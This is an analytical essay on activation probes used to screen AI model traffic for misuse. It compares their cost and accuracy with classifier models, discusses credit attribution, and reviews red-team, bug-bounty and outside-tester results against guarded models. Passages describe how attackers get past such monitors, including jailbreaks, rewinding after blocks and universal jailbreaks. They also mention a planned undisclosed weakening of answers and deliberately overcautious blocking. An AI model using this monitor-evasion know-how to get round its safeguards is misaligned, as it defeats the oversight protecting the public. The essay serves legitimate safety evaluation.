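The selected probe falls between Flash and Flash Lite on the weighted figure, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model. The results for each type of attack are more informative. The probe tied with Flash on short attacks and did better on long ones and known jailbreaks, but it missed almost twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash did. Its training data had only 41 attacks of this kind.

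The paper's text says that the selected design, when scored by its highest tokens, outperforms all the language models, but its results table gives that design a weighted error of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro. An appendix reports a second set of results in which a missed attack counts a fifth as much. There the selected probe does beat every language model, with a weighted error of 0.88% against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But this result requires a higher threshold, at which the probe misses 16.7% of the short attacks instead of 8.6%. The language models gave a plain yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust. Which detector is better therefore depends on how many missed attacks a developer would accept to avoid one false alarm.

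The error bars are also wide, and they measure different things for probes and language models. A probe's error bars show how much the result would change with a new set of a hundred starting points, while a language model's show the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts. Some test sets were small. The error rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 such conversations. A gap of half a percentage point between Flash and a probe is too small to settle which is better. The differences between probe designs are much clearer. In repeated resampling, the selected probe beat the linear ones every time.

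### Do probes and classifier models make the same mistakes?

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested how far a probe's mistakes overlap with a classifier model's by ranking the same red-team exchanges with each detector. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less in their rankings than two classifier models did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. It also did better than averaging the scores of the two classifier models, which costs more to run.

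They then built an offline cascade in which the classifier ran only when the probe's score was high. The cascade missed fewer attacks than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute, so the classifier must have run on only about 1% of the traffic. The researchers chose the best mix of the two scores for each pair of detectors on the test set itself, which tends to make the result look better than it is. For the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, though, an equal mix was close to the best, so the choice probably made little difference.

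Other teams saw the same pattern with different models. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error from a probe backed by Flash than from Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They give the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The reported cost fits 3% better, unless those prompts were shorter than average. Most of the error bars overlap, as in their other results.

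In the LASR Labs study, averaging the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model improved the result, even though that model alone did worse than the probe. The study's cascade sent cases with middling probe scores to a language model, and typically matched that model's accuracy with a half to a third of the compute. The cascade never beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The savings were smaller than in the Anthropic and Google DeepMind tests because the language model still read a large share of the cases, 40% in one example.

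Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that screening prompts with a weak detector sometimes made the strongest classifier in their two-stage system slightly more accurate. The detector removed harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged by mistake, and few harmful ones, without changing the classifier's scores. The researchers warn that this may fail against a real attacker, who only needs to fool the first stage.

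### When the test data come from somewhere else

Several critics argue that good probe results partly reflect the way researchers build test sets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless, with 105,000 samples in total. A probe can do well on such data by recognising which dataset a sample came from. For example, all the emails come from one harmless collection, so a probe can label anything formatted like an office email as harmless. A classifier trained to identify the source dataset from features of the activations was right 96.6% of the time.

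To remove this shortcut, Fomin trained each probe on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out. The AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 8 to 16.5 percentage points across four models. Standard remedies such as reweighting the samples did not close the gap. At equal false-positive rates, the probes still beat two dedicated guard models and a prompted Llama on attacks hidden in outside material and on attacks against AI agents. Part of that lead arose because the guard models accept only plain text and so did not receive the descriptions of the agent's tools.

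*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a larger drop in accuracy. Probes that were over 98% accurate on data similar to their training data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on data unlike it. Some fell to near zero, mislabelling almost every example.

That result is compatible with a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, while accuracy also depends on the threshold, which seems to transfer much worse. For example, in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on the XSTest benchmark scored 0.878 to 0.931 AUC on it and 0.669 to 0.840 on an independent one. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, they caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other set. A developer that moved such a probe to a new product without resetting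 the threshold would lose most of its protection.

A small amount of labelled data from the target setting improves a probe a lot. McKenzie and colleagues raised their probe's mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 examples, and to over 0.97 with 256. With 256 examples, the probe beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but the researchers didn't give the language models the same examples to learn from. Real misuse is rare, so a developer may struggle to find even 32 harmful cases. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that a few may be enough if harmless examples are plentiful, though one of its main tests was spam detection, which is easy for a modern language model.

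Another remedy changes the probe's input. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested suffix probes after adding an instruction to classify the input, then removed the instruction before the model answered. This raised the AUC by up to about 4 points on datasets left out of training, and it also helped the kinds of probe that Kramár and colleagues had tested. Asking the model to sort inputs into unexplained categories "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The improvement seems to come from preparing the model to make a decision, and it doesn't prove that the probe has found a concept of harm.

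Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, gave detectors a written rule and a case, then deleted the rule or swapped it for another. Accuracy stayed the same for every guard model and activation probe they tested. For example, a detector that flagged a company for keeping personal data for 400 days, against a 90-day limit, was just as likely to flag it when the limit was removed. On data from unseen sources, their own very simple probe scored a mean AUROC of 0.728, the same as a model that only weighs which words appear. Only a language model that reasoned step by step took the rule into account. This is a serious criticism of probes, but it applies equally to the fast classifier models that a probe would replace.

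Harmless variation in the text can also cause probe errors. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos shift the activations sharply at the mistyped word and that the effect fades over the following text. This probably affects a probe that reads a single position more than one that combines many. In the LASR Labs study, a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit was classified as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

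### From detection scores to weight

All the tests so far used fixed examples, but an attacker can keep trying until something works. Kramár and colleagues included one set of attacks that a language model had written to get past safeguards. They counted an attack as a success only if the detector missed it and the model's answer was at least as harmful as one from a Gemini version without safety training. Flash missed 20.7% of these attacks, Pro 33.9% and the selected probe 42.5%. Another probe missed only 3.9%, but it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

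The researchers call this test adaptive, but each attack in the final version was a single attempt. They had first let the attacker learn from its failures over ten rounds, which worked no better than ten separate tries. Skilled people with more time might do better, so the test probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve against any of these detectors.

The experiments show that compute is a poor guide to accuracy. Kramár and colleagues report that three of their probes take almost the same compute to run, yet a simple linear probe had a weighted error of 8.63%, while the other two had 2.64% and 2.53%. Flash Lite used thousands of times more compute than any of them and had a weighted error of 3.71%. Someone who saw only the compute figures would rank Flash Lite far above all three probes and couldn't tell which probes were more accurate.

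The gap may widen as the number of monitors grows. *GateWatch* (2026) replaces the probe's long list of weights with short, readable rules over a few features, and its developers stress-tested a thousand of these monitors running at once. The best ordinary probe was still more accurate than the rule-based monitors.

The offline cascade test by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues comes closest to measuring a probe's weight. Removing the probe and sending everything to the Haiku-based classifier would let more attacks through and use a hundred times as much compute. Both differences are values of $L(S \text{ without } i) - L(S)$, but only for a stack of two detectors and a fixed set of old attacks. A live stack also has trained refusals, account bans and offline monitoring, any of which might catch what the probe catches. Its attackers adapt to whatever blocks them, and its users send harmless requests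 that no test set includes. A developer would have to run the live system with and without the probe on real traffic, and let red-teamers attack both versions, to find the probe's weight there.

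## One production system measured several ways

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also ran a cascade on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They call this a shadow deployment, which usually means scoring live traffic without acting on the scores. A linear probe screened every exchange and escalated suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

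The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, the probe would therefore pass 945,000 by itself and escalate 55,000, of which about 500 would end in a flag. These figures give several different answers to how important the probe is:

| Measure | Probe | Classifier model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (exchanges it reads) | 100% | 5.5% |
| Exchanges it settles alone | 94.5% | 0% |
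| Flags it contributes to | 100% | 100% |
| Coefficient in the final score | 55% | 45% |
| Share of screening compute | about 0.15% | about 99.85% |

The compute shares use the Gemma models from the earlier cost example.

Coverage doesn't depend on accuracy. A filter that escalated a random 5.5% of exchanges would also process every exchange and clear 94.5% without escalation, but it would let through 94.5% of attacks. Most of the decisions the probe makes alone are easy because almost all traffic is harmless. Its effectiveness depends on how many attacks are among the 945,000 exchanges it passes, which the exchange count doesn't measure.

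### What the 55% means

For escalated exchanges, the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

where each $z$ is a logit, the raw score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. It is tempting to conclude that the probe has 55% of the influence over the verdict. But suppose engineers stored the probe's logits on a scale ten times as large. They would cut its coefficient to 0.055 to keep every verdict the same. Rescaled to add up to one, with the threshold adjusted to match, the coefficients would be 11% and 89%, and the system would flag exactly the same exchanges.

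A component's influence depends on its coefficient multiplied by the spread of its scores. If the two logits have standard deviations $s_P$ and $s_C$ and are uncorrelated, the probe accounts for this share of the variance in the final score:

$$\frac{0.55^2 s_P^2}{0.55^2 s_P^2 + 0.45^2 s_C^2}$$

If the probe's logits and the classifier model's logits have equal spread, the probe's share is 60%. It drops to 14% if the classifier model's logits have three times the spread of the probe's, and rises to 93% if the probe's have three times the spread of the classifier model's.

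League tables have the same problem. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who scores staff by averaging their marks for publications, teaching and administration. If the publication marks have seven times the variance of the others, they become 49 times as important, measured by squared correlation with the final score. Equalising the variances doesn't fully solve this, because correlated components raise each other's importance. If the variances are equal but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each is almost three times as important as publications.

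The probe and the classifier model probably produce correlated logits too, since both look for the same kind of harm. The "effective weight", which Paruolo and colleagues take from older work on psychological testing, is one way to account for this. It is the covariance of a component's weighted score with the final score, divided by the variance of the final score. If the two logits have equal spreads, the probe's effective weight is between 55% and 60% for any correlation from 0 to 1, so the coefficient is a reasonable estimate of it. Paruolo and colleagues prefer squared correlation with the final score because effective weights can be negative. But when the correlation between the logits is 0.5, that measure gives 80% for the probe and 70% for the classifier model. These add up to 150%, so they can't be shares of one total.

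The spreads of the probe's scores and the classifier model's logits are probably not equal. The formula applies only to escalated exchanges, which all scored above the probe's threshold, so the lower part of the probe's range is missing. The classifier's logits can still range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The probe may therefore have much less than 55% of the influence over the final verdict, although it alone determines which exchanges get one.

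*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a formula for making each component contribute exactly as much as the designer intended. This suits an index like the dean's, whose weights express a judgement about importance. A safeguard developer instead wants to catch as many attacks as possible for a given number of false alarms, and the best coefficients for that need not match anyone's view of importance. To measure the probe's influence on verdicts, a developer could rescore the escalated exchanges with the classifier model alone, set the threshold to produce the same number of flags, and count how many verdicts change.

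### The compute needed to replace the probe

Cunningham and colleagues compare four generations of the system. The first used separate classifier models for prompts and answers. The second, the exchange classifier, evaluates each answer together with its prompt, which makes disguised requests easier to catch. The third is a cascade in which a small classifier model screens traffic for a larger one, and the fourth uses a probe in the cascade.

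| System | Relative compute | Added to serving compute, if 100 means 23.7% | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

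The cascade without a probe is the best available estimate of what Anthropic would run if probes didn't exist. It needs 24.3 more units of compute than the cascade with one. Each hundred units equals 23.7% of the compute needed to run the guarded model, so the probe saves about 5.8% of that compute. This saving is almost seven times the compute used by the whole cascade with the probe. If running the guarded model cost a billion dollars a year, the probe would save roughly $58 million a year.

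The conversion assumes that the oldest system in the table had the 23.7% overhead that *Constitutional Classifiers* reported for its own system. The paper's system used classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers took a thousand exchanges from Claude.ai, counted the tokens each model would process, and multiplied by Anthropic's public prices. The figure is therefore a ratio of prices, which may not match the ratio of FLOPs. It also depends on the traffic sampled. The average exchange had about 19,300 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens, so prompts made up 97% of the tokens the classifiers processed.

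Anthropic also says the system with the probe would add about 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which allows a rough check of the first estimate. If 3.5 units equal 1%, the probe saves about 6.9 points. Since "about 1%" could mean 0.5% to 1.5%, the saving could be 3.5 to 10.4 points. The two estimates may not be independent, because Anthropic could have reached its 1% by multiplying 23.7% by 0.035 and rounding up.

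The formula for a cascade's compute, $C_1 + f \cdot C_2$, helps show where the saving comes from. The probe uses close to zero compute, so almost all of the 3.5 units go to the classifier model, which reads 5.5% of traffic. Reading all traffic would take it about 64 units. In the cascade without a probe, the screening model was about a third the size of Haiku 4.5, so it would use about 21 units. That leaves 6.6 of the 27.8 units for the second stage, enough to read about 10% of traffic. On this estimate, about 21 of the 24.3 units saved come from no longer running a screening model on all traffic, and about 3 come from escalating less. The estimate assumes that compute grows in proportion to model size, that escalated exchanges are of average length, and that both cascades run their models equally efficiently.

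In their conference abstract, Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Relative to the oldest system, the reduction is about 29-fold. The cascade without a probe had already cut the exchange classifier's compute 5.4-fold, partly through more efficient ways of running the models, and adding the probe cut it a further eightfold. The probe accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement when measured by ratio, but 17% when measured by units of compute saved (24.3 of 146.5). Both calculations are correct, so the probe's share of the saving is ambiguous unless the method is stated.

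An earlier version of the abstract reportedly gave the 5.4-fold saving and described probes as exploratory work. Someone counting techniques from that version would have recorded a cascade of two classifier models and no probe in the main system.

### Is the system with a probe harder to break?

Anthropic calls the cascade with a probe substantially more robust than its predecessors. Red-teamers found five serious vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts on the cascade without a probe and one in about 198,000 attempts on the cascade with one, a 42% lower rate. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

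At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.74 vulnerabilities on average. If they occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding one or none is

$$e^{-1.74}(1 + 1.74) \approx 0.48$$

So even if the probe had made no difference to robustness, a result at least this good would occur about 48% of the time.

This calculation treats the old rate as exact, although it is based on only five events. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, describe a standard test that avoids this problem. They use it at Microsoft to check whether new software makes cloud machines fail more often. The test takes the total number of events as fixed and calculates how they would divide between two groups with equal rates. The cascade without a probe received 74% of all attempts, so if the rates were equal, each of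 the six vulnerabilities had a 74% chance of turning up there. Five or more of the six would turn up there 51% of the time.

Even finding no vulnerabilities wouldn't have shown that the rate had fallen, since that would happen 18% of the time at the old rate. Red-teamers would have needed about 341,000 attempts without a success to bring that probability down to 5%. If the rate did fall by 42%, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the change would need roughly six million attempts on each system.

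The data are also compatible with a system that is easier to break. The 95% confidence interval for one event in 198,000 attempts runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. The upper end is three times the rate for the cascade without a probe and higher than the rate for the oldest system.

The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort. The campaign against the system with the probe took an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 attempts an hour, so many were probably quick variations on the same idea. Pandey and colleagues note that real event counts often vary more than the Poisson model assumes, which would make the evidence even weaker. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the single successful attack took 30 hours to develop, longer than the fastest success against each earlier system. But the fastest of five attacks will usually be quicker than a single attack, even if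 the two systems are equally strong.

Other differences between the campaigns make it harder to give the probe credit for any change:

- The guarded models differed, and a newer model may refuse more attacks by itself.
- For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers sample questions with scoring guides.
- The maximum bounty rose from $25,000 to $35,000, with a larger share of the money for attacks that worked on many questions.
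- The count includes only attempts by users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, so a system's own refusals affect how many attempts it appears to have faced.

Anthropic changed the questions and rewards for both cascades, so those changes mostly affect comparisons with the two older systems. Software errors can also distort counts this small. In the red-teaming for *Constitutional Classifiers*, one apparent universal jailbreak came from a bug that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. A single error of that kind would double the number of vulnerabilities counted for the system with the probe.

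Measuring the compute saving doesn't depend on rare events, so a month of traffic is enough to establish that the classifier model processed about one exchange in eighteen. Sampling error could not plausibly account for an eightfold difference.

### Does it block fewer harmless requests?

Anthropic also says the new system refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the original, comparing 0.05% with 0.38%. The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, which measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The increase was only 19 conversations, so the true figure could easily have been anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old system and found that it flagged 0.073% of traffic, which would make the reduction 32%.

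The cascade without a probe flagged 0.036%. The rate rose by 0.014 points after the probe was added, or about 140 more flags per million exchanges. This fits the offline finding that the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the classifier models did, but it isn't proof. The rates cover all flagged traffic, so some of the extra flags may be real misuse. The traffic also came from different periods, and each system had its own thresholds. The paper is inconsistent about when the 0.05% was measured. The main text describes a month of shadow deployment, while an appendix says the rates come from the first week after deployment.

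Compared with the cascade that preceded it, the probe saves a lot of compute, has an uncertain effect on safety, and may make wrongful blocking slightly worse. A developer could probably trade some of these effects against each other by moving the thresholds. For example, it could use part of the saved compute to escalate more exchanges, so that fewer attacks would get past the probe.

### What takes the probe's place

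These weights all depend on the assumption that a small classifier model would replace the probe, and other assumptions give very different results. If engineers deleted the probe and changed nothing else, no exchange would reach the classifier model, so the cascade would stop no attacks and use almost no compute. If they sent every exchange to the classifier model instead, screening compute would rise about eighteenfold, from 0.8% to about 15% of serving compute. Sending it a random 5.5% of exchanges would keep compute the same but leave 94.5% of attacks unexamined.

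Researchers who study how models use their inputs face the same choice. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, analysed 26 methods that measure an input's importance by removing it. The methods differ in how they remove the input, which result they measure, and how they summarise the effect. In one case in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most inputs' importance scores changed sign when the inputs were replaced with their averages instead of zeros. The paper doesn't treat this as an error, since the two baselines answer different questions, but it says researchers should state which one they used.

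Removal effects also need not add up to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* discusses estimates of the share of oesophageal cancer deaths that would be prevented by removing each of five risk factors, such as smoking and alcohol. The estimates add up to 115.8% because some deaths require more than one factor and are counted once for each. In a cascade where a flag needs both the probe and the classifier model, removing either one loses every flag, so the two removal effects add up to 200%. If two filters miss exactly the same attacks, their removal effects add up to zero.

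### Dividing the credit between two layers

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, always produces shares that add up to the total. It considers every order in which the parts could have joined, records how much each part adds when it arrives, and averages the results. Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021), in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, use it to value classifiers that vote together. If $v$ is the number of attacks that a set of layers stops, the share of a probe $P$ working with a classifier model $C$ is

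$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(P) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(P, C) - v(C)\big]$$

The rule has some attractive properties. It gives nothing to a layer that never changes the result, and equal shares to two layers that always add the same amount. But applying it still requires deciding what each layer would do without the other.

In an invented example with 1,000 attacks, the probe alone would stop 900, the classifier model alone would stop 940 if it read all traffic, and the two together would stop 970. The probe's share is the average of the 900 it stops alone and the 30 it adds to the classifier model, or 465 attacks. The classifier model's share is the average of the 940 it stops alone and the 70 it adds to the probe, or 505.

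Suppose the developer can run the classifier model on at most 5.5% of traffic. Without the probe to choose the exchanges, the classifier model would run on a random sample and stop about 52 attacks. Under this limit, the probe's share rises to 909 attacks and the classifier model's falls to 61. If neither layer can stop any attacks alone, each layer's share is 485.

| Assumption (all numbers invented) | Probe alone stops | Classifier model alone stops | Probe's share | Classifier model's share |
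|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either layer can screen all traffic | 900 | 940 | 48% | 52% |
| The classifier model can read only 5.5% | 900 | 52 | 94% | 6% |
| Neither layer works without the other | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The detectors are equally accurate in the first two cases, and only the compute budget differs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, likewise found that different ways of setting up Shapley values to explain a model's predictions gave very different results, and some gave credit to inputs the model didn't use. For a cascade, the version with a compute limit seems the most realistic, because developers adopt cascades to avoid running a large classifier on everything.

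Including preference training in the comparison requires data on more combinations of safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* provides some, although that system had no probe. The researchers tested a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme on several versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against the trained model. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. With the safeguards added in this order, training removed 2 percentage points, the prompt classifier 12 and the answer classifier 1.5. The answer classifier might have removed far more if added first.

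To calculate a Shapley share for training, we also need the success rate with classifiers but no training, which the published results don't include. If the classifiers stopped the same fraction of successful attacks with or without training, that rate would be about 0.6%, and training would get roughly 7% of the credit. This almost certainly understates its importance, because the sample came from people trying to get past the classifiers. They often reworded questions to look harmless, and training does little against such requests. Training matters more when someone asks for something harmful directly, or asks about one of the many subjects the classifiers don't cover.

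## Where probes run today and what outside testers found

Five months after the shadow test on Sonnet 4.5 ended, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model that depends on the same kind of cascade. Claude Mythos 5 is a version of the same model that goes to vetted organisations with some of Fable 5's extra safeguards lifted. In the June 2026 system card for both versions, Anthropic describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse and escalates suspicious conversations to a classifier model, and the decision to block depends on both.

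Anthropic trained this classifier on attacks from its own automated red-teamers and on harmful exchanges that it altered to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most. It favoured long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it sees those as the route to widespread abuse.

The July card for Claude Opus 5 confirms that probes monitor its traffic too, since Anthropic took some of its test conversations from those flagged by its "monitoring linear probes". NeuralTrust, a security company, describes the same two-stage design for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic described the cascade again for Fable 5.1, but with a probe that escalates "cyber related" traffic instead of traffic that looks suspicious, as the June probe did. If the wording is precise, the newer probe mostly identifies the topic, and the classifier model determines whether the traffic is harmful.

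It is less certain whether Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have probes. Anthropic's summary of Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards says they enforce the same policy as Opus 5's and are about as robust as Fable 5.1's, but it doesn't mention a probe. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions only "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". Both models probably have probes, because Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.1's direct successor.

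Anthropic has also considered changing activations in a live model instead of only reading them. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the first version of the Fable 5 card about requests that might speed up AI research. Anthropic planned to make the model less effective for about 0.03% of traffic without telling the user. One possible method was steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. Anthropic later replaced this plan with a fallback to an Opus model. A forecaster counting "internals-based methods" in June would have had to decide whether to include a method that weakens answers alongside one that detects misuse.

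### OpenAI, Google and everyone else

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, but only on the two stronger models, Sol and Terra. The smallest model, Luna, has the older kind of topic classifier and the safety reasoner. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to what each model can do. Saving compute can't have been the reason to leave the probe off Luna, since a probe adds almost nothing to the compute a model uses. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, also has activation classifiers.

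Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't name the versions or say how much traffic the probes monitor. Their experiments used Gemini 2.5, and because a probe works with only one model, those experiments can't show whether Gemini 4 has a probe.

Nobody has so far confirmed a live probe at xAI, Meta or the Chinese laboratories, but that is weak evidence that they have none. Developers have a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI, for example, says it left details out of the public GPT-5.6 card because they might help attackers. Developers may also use a broader word for probes. In its August post on Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic writes about "classifiers" and never mentions a probe, although its Sonnet 4.5 cascade used one to detect requests about biological weapons. Companies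 that release open models, such as Meta and Moonshot, can run a probe on their own services, but they can't make anyone else who downloads the model do so.

| Model | Live probe? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Yes, for cyber | Anthropic describes the cascade in both cards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, for cyber | Anthropic took test data from its monitoring probes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Probably | Both closely follow models with probes |
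| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Yes, for biology, chemistry and cyber | OpenAI describes the classifiers in its cards |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | OpenAI limits activation classifiers to Sol and Terra |
| Gemini | Yes, in unnamed versions | Kramár and colleagues report the deployment |
| xAI, Meta and Chinese models | Unknown | No confirmed case |

Luna is the only entry where the developer's own description rules out a probe.

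### How much an attacker loses when Fable 5 blocks a request

On most interfaces, when Fable 5 blocks a cyber request, the user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The safeguards therefore deprive an attacker of roughly the difference in ability between the two models. Anthropic measured this by testing Mythos 5, whose results show what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
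|---|---|---|---|
| Write a working exploit from known Firefox crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |
| Reach successive stages of an exploit against Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
| Find a flaw in open-source software and develop it to a serious level | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 points |
| Reproduce a known vulnerability from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |

If success on these tasks is a fair proxy for harm, the right-hand column approximates the weight of Fable 5's whole cyber screen, defined as $L(S \text{ without } i) - L(S)$. The values range from about 6 to 80 points. Opus 4.8 is already good at reproducing known vulnerabilities, so blocking Fable 5 from doing this achieves little, but Opus 4.8 is much worse at turning a crash into a working exploit. The differences also depend on which other models attackers can get. If a model as capable as Mythos 5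 became available without safeguards, the weight of Fable 5's screen would fall to nearly zero, even with the same probe.

The estimate assumes that the screen catches these tasks. On the Chrome test, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Nobody was trying to hide anything in those attempts, though, so the test provides little evidence of how well the screen works against jailbreaks.

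### Attacks on the whole system

Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful. The attacker tried to get the guarded model to complete a set of short cyber tasks, including exploiting vulnerabilities and writing ransomware. It had up to 400 turns and could go back to an earlier point whenever a safeguard blocked it. Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually do, so that failures would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both under their default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5.

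The probe does not explain all of the fall from 57% to 5%, because Fable 5 also differs from the Opus models in its training and in how cautiously its classifiers are set. When Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic wrote that it had given the model a wider "safety margin" than earlier ones, which means that it blocks many requests that are probably harmless to be surer of catching the harmful ones. Any detector set to be that cautious would have produced some of the drop.

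The bug bounty drew the most attacks. By June 5, members of the public had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took about 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, which was protected by the same classifier model as Fable 5 and by a probe. The probe was trained on the same data as Fable 5's but fitted to Opus 4.8's activations. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

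The private result adds almost no information. At the public contest's rate of two successes per 100,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 successes on average, so zero was the likely result. Even if Fable 5 were fifty times as easy to break, the chance of seeing no successes would still be 14%. Anthropic also notes that participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block.

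Rewinding matters because long attacks give a detector many chances. If a screen has the same chance $h$ of flagging each turn, the chance that an attacker gets through $n$ turns without a flag is

$$(1-h)^n$$

An average of 27 turns before a flag would correspond to $h$ of about 3.7%. A screen that weak would miss more than 96% of single turns but stop about 98% of hundred-turn attacks. However, an attacker who can rewind loses only one turn to each flag and needs about 104 turns instead of 100. The automated attacker could rewind and still completed only 5% of its tasks, so Fable 5's screen must be blocking the important steps repeatedly rather than catching them by luck.

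The formula also fails if one jailbreak works on every turn, because the turns are then no longer separate chances to catch the attacker. This is why OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks. It reasons that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would have to do far more work.

### What the outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Fable 5's launch safeguards with manual and automated attacks. Within a few hours, its red-teamers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single harmful cyber questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. Testing was still under way when Anthropic published these interim results.

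Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested the same launch safeguards and reported that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful cyber requests, even with 30 public jailbreaks. This is compatible with UK AISI's result because the partner used attacks that Anthropic could have known about, while UK AISI developed a new one. A test made up of published jailbreaks measures how well a developer has kept up with known attacks, and will usually make a system look stronger than it is against a skilled attacker.

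Companies that specialise in this work had mixed results. Trajectory Labs found one way to exploit a Firefox vulnerability using Opus 4.8 behind Fable-style safeguards. It developed the approach on an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success. ALICE couldn't complete any of the tasks but found that the safeguards inconsistently blocked requests near the boundary between legitimate and harmful work.

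Outside Anthropic's own programme, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly ran authorised multi-step exploitation work in launch week and found that Fable 5 handed every turn to Opus 4.8, according to Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*. In the same article, Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger argued that such safeguards fail against even lazy attackers. The testing so far doesn't support his claim, at least for long tasks, but the UK AISI result supports a milder claim that a skilled team can make progress in a few days. Anthropic expects its classifiers to hold for "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, and plans to fix universal jailbreaks when they become public.

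Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* adds that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after an update and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic reports the researchers' view secondhand and gives no success rate or description of the attacks, so this account deserves less weight than UK AISI's own words.

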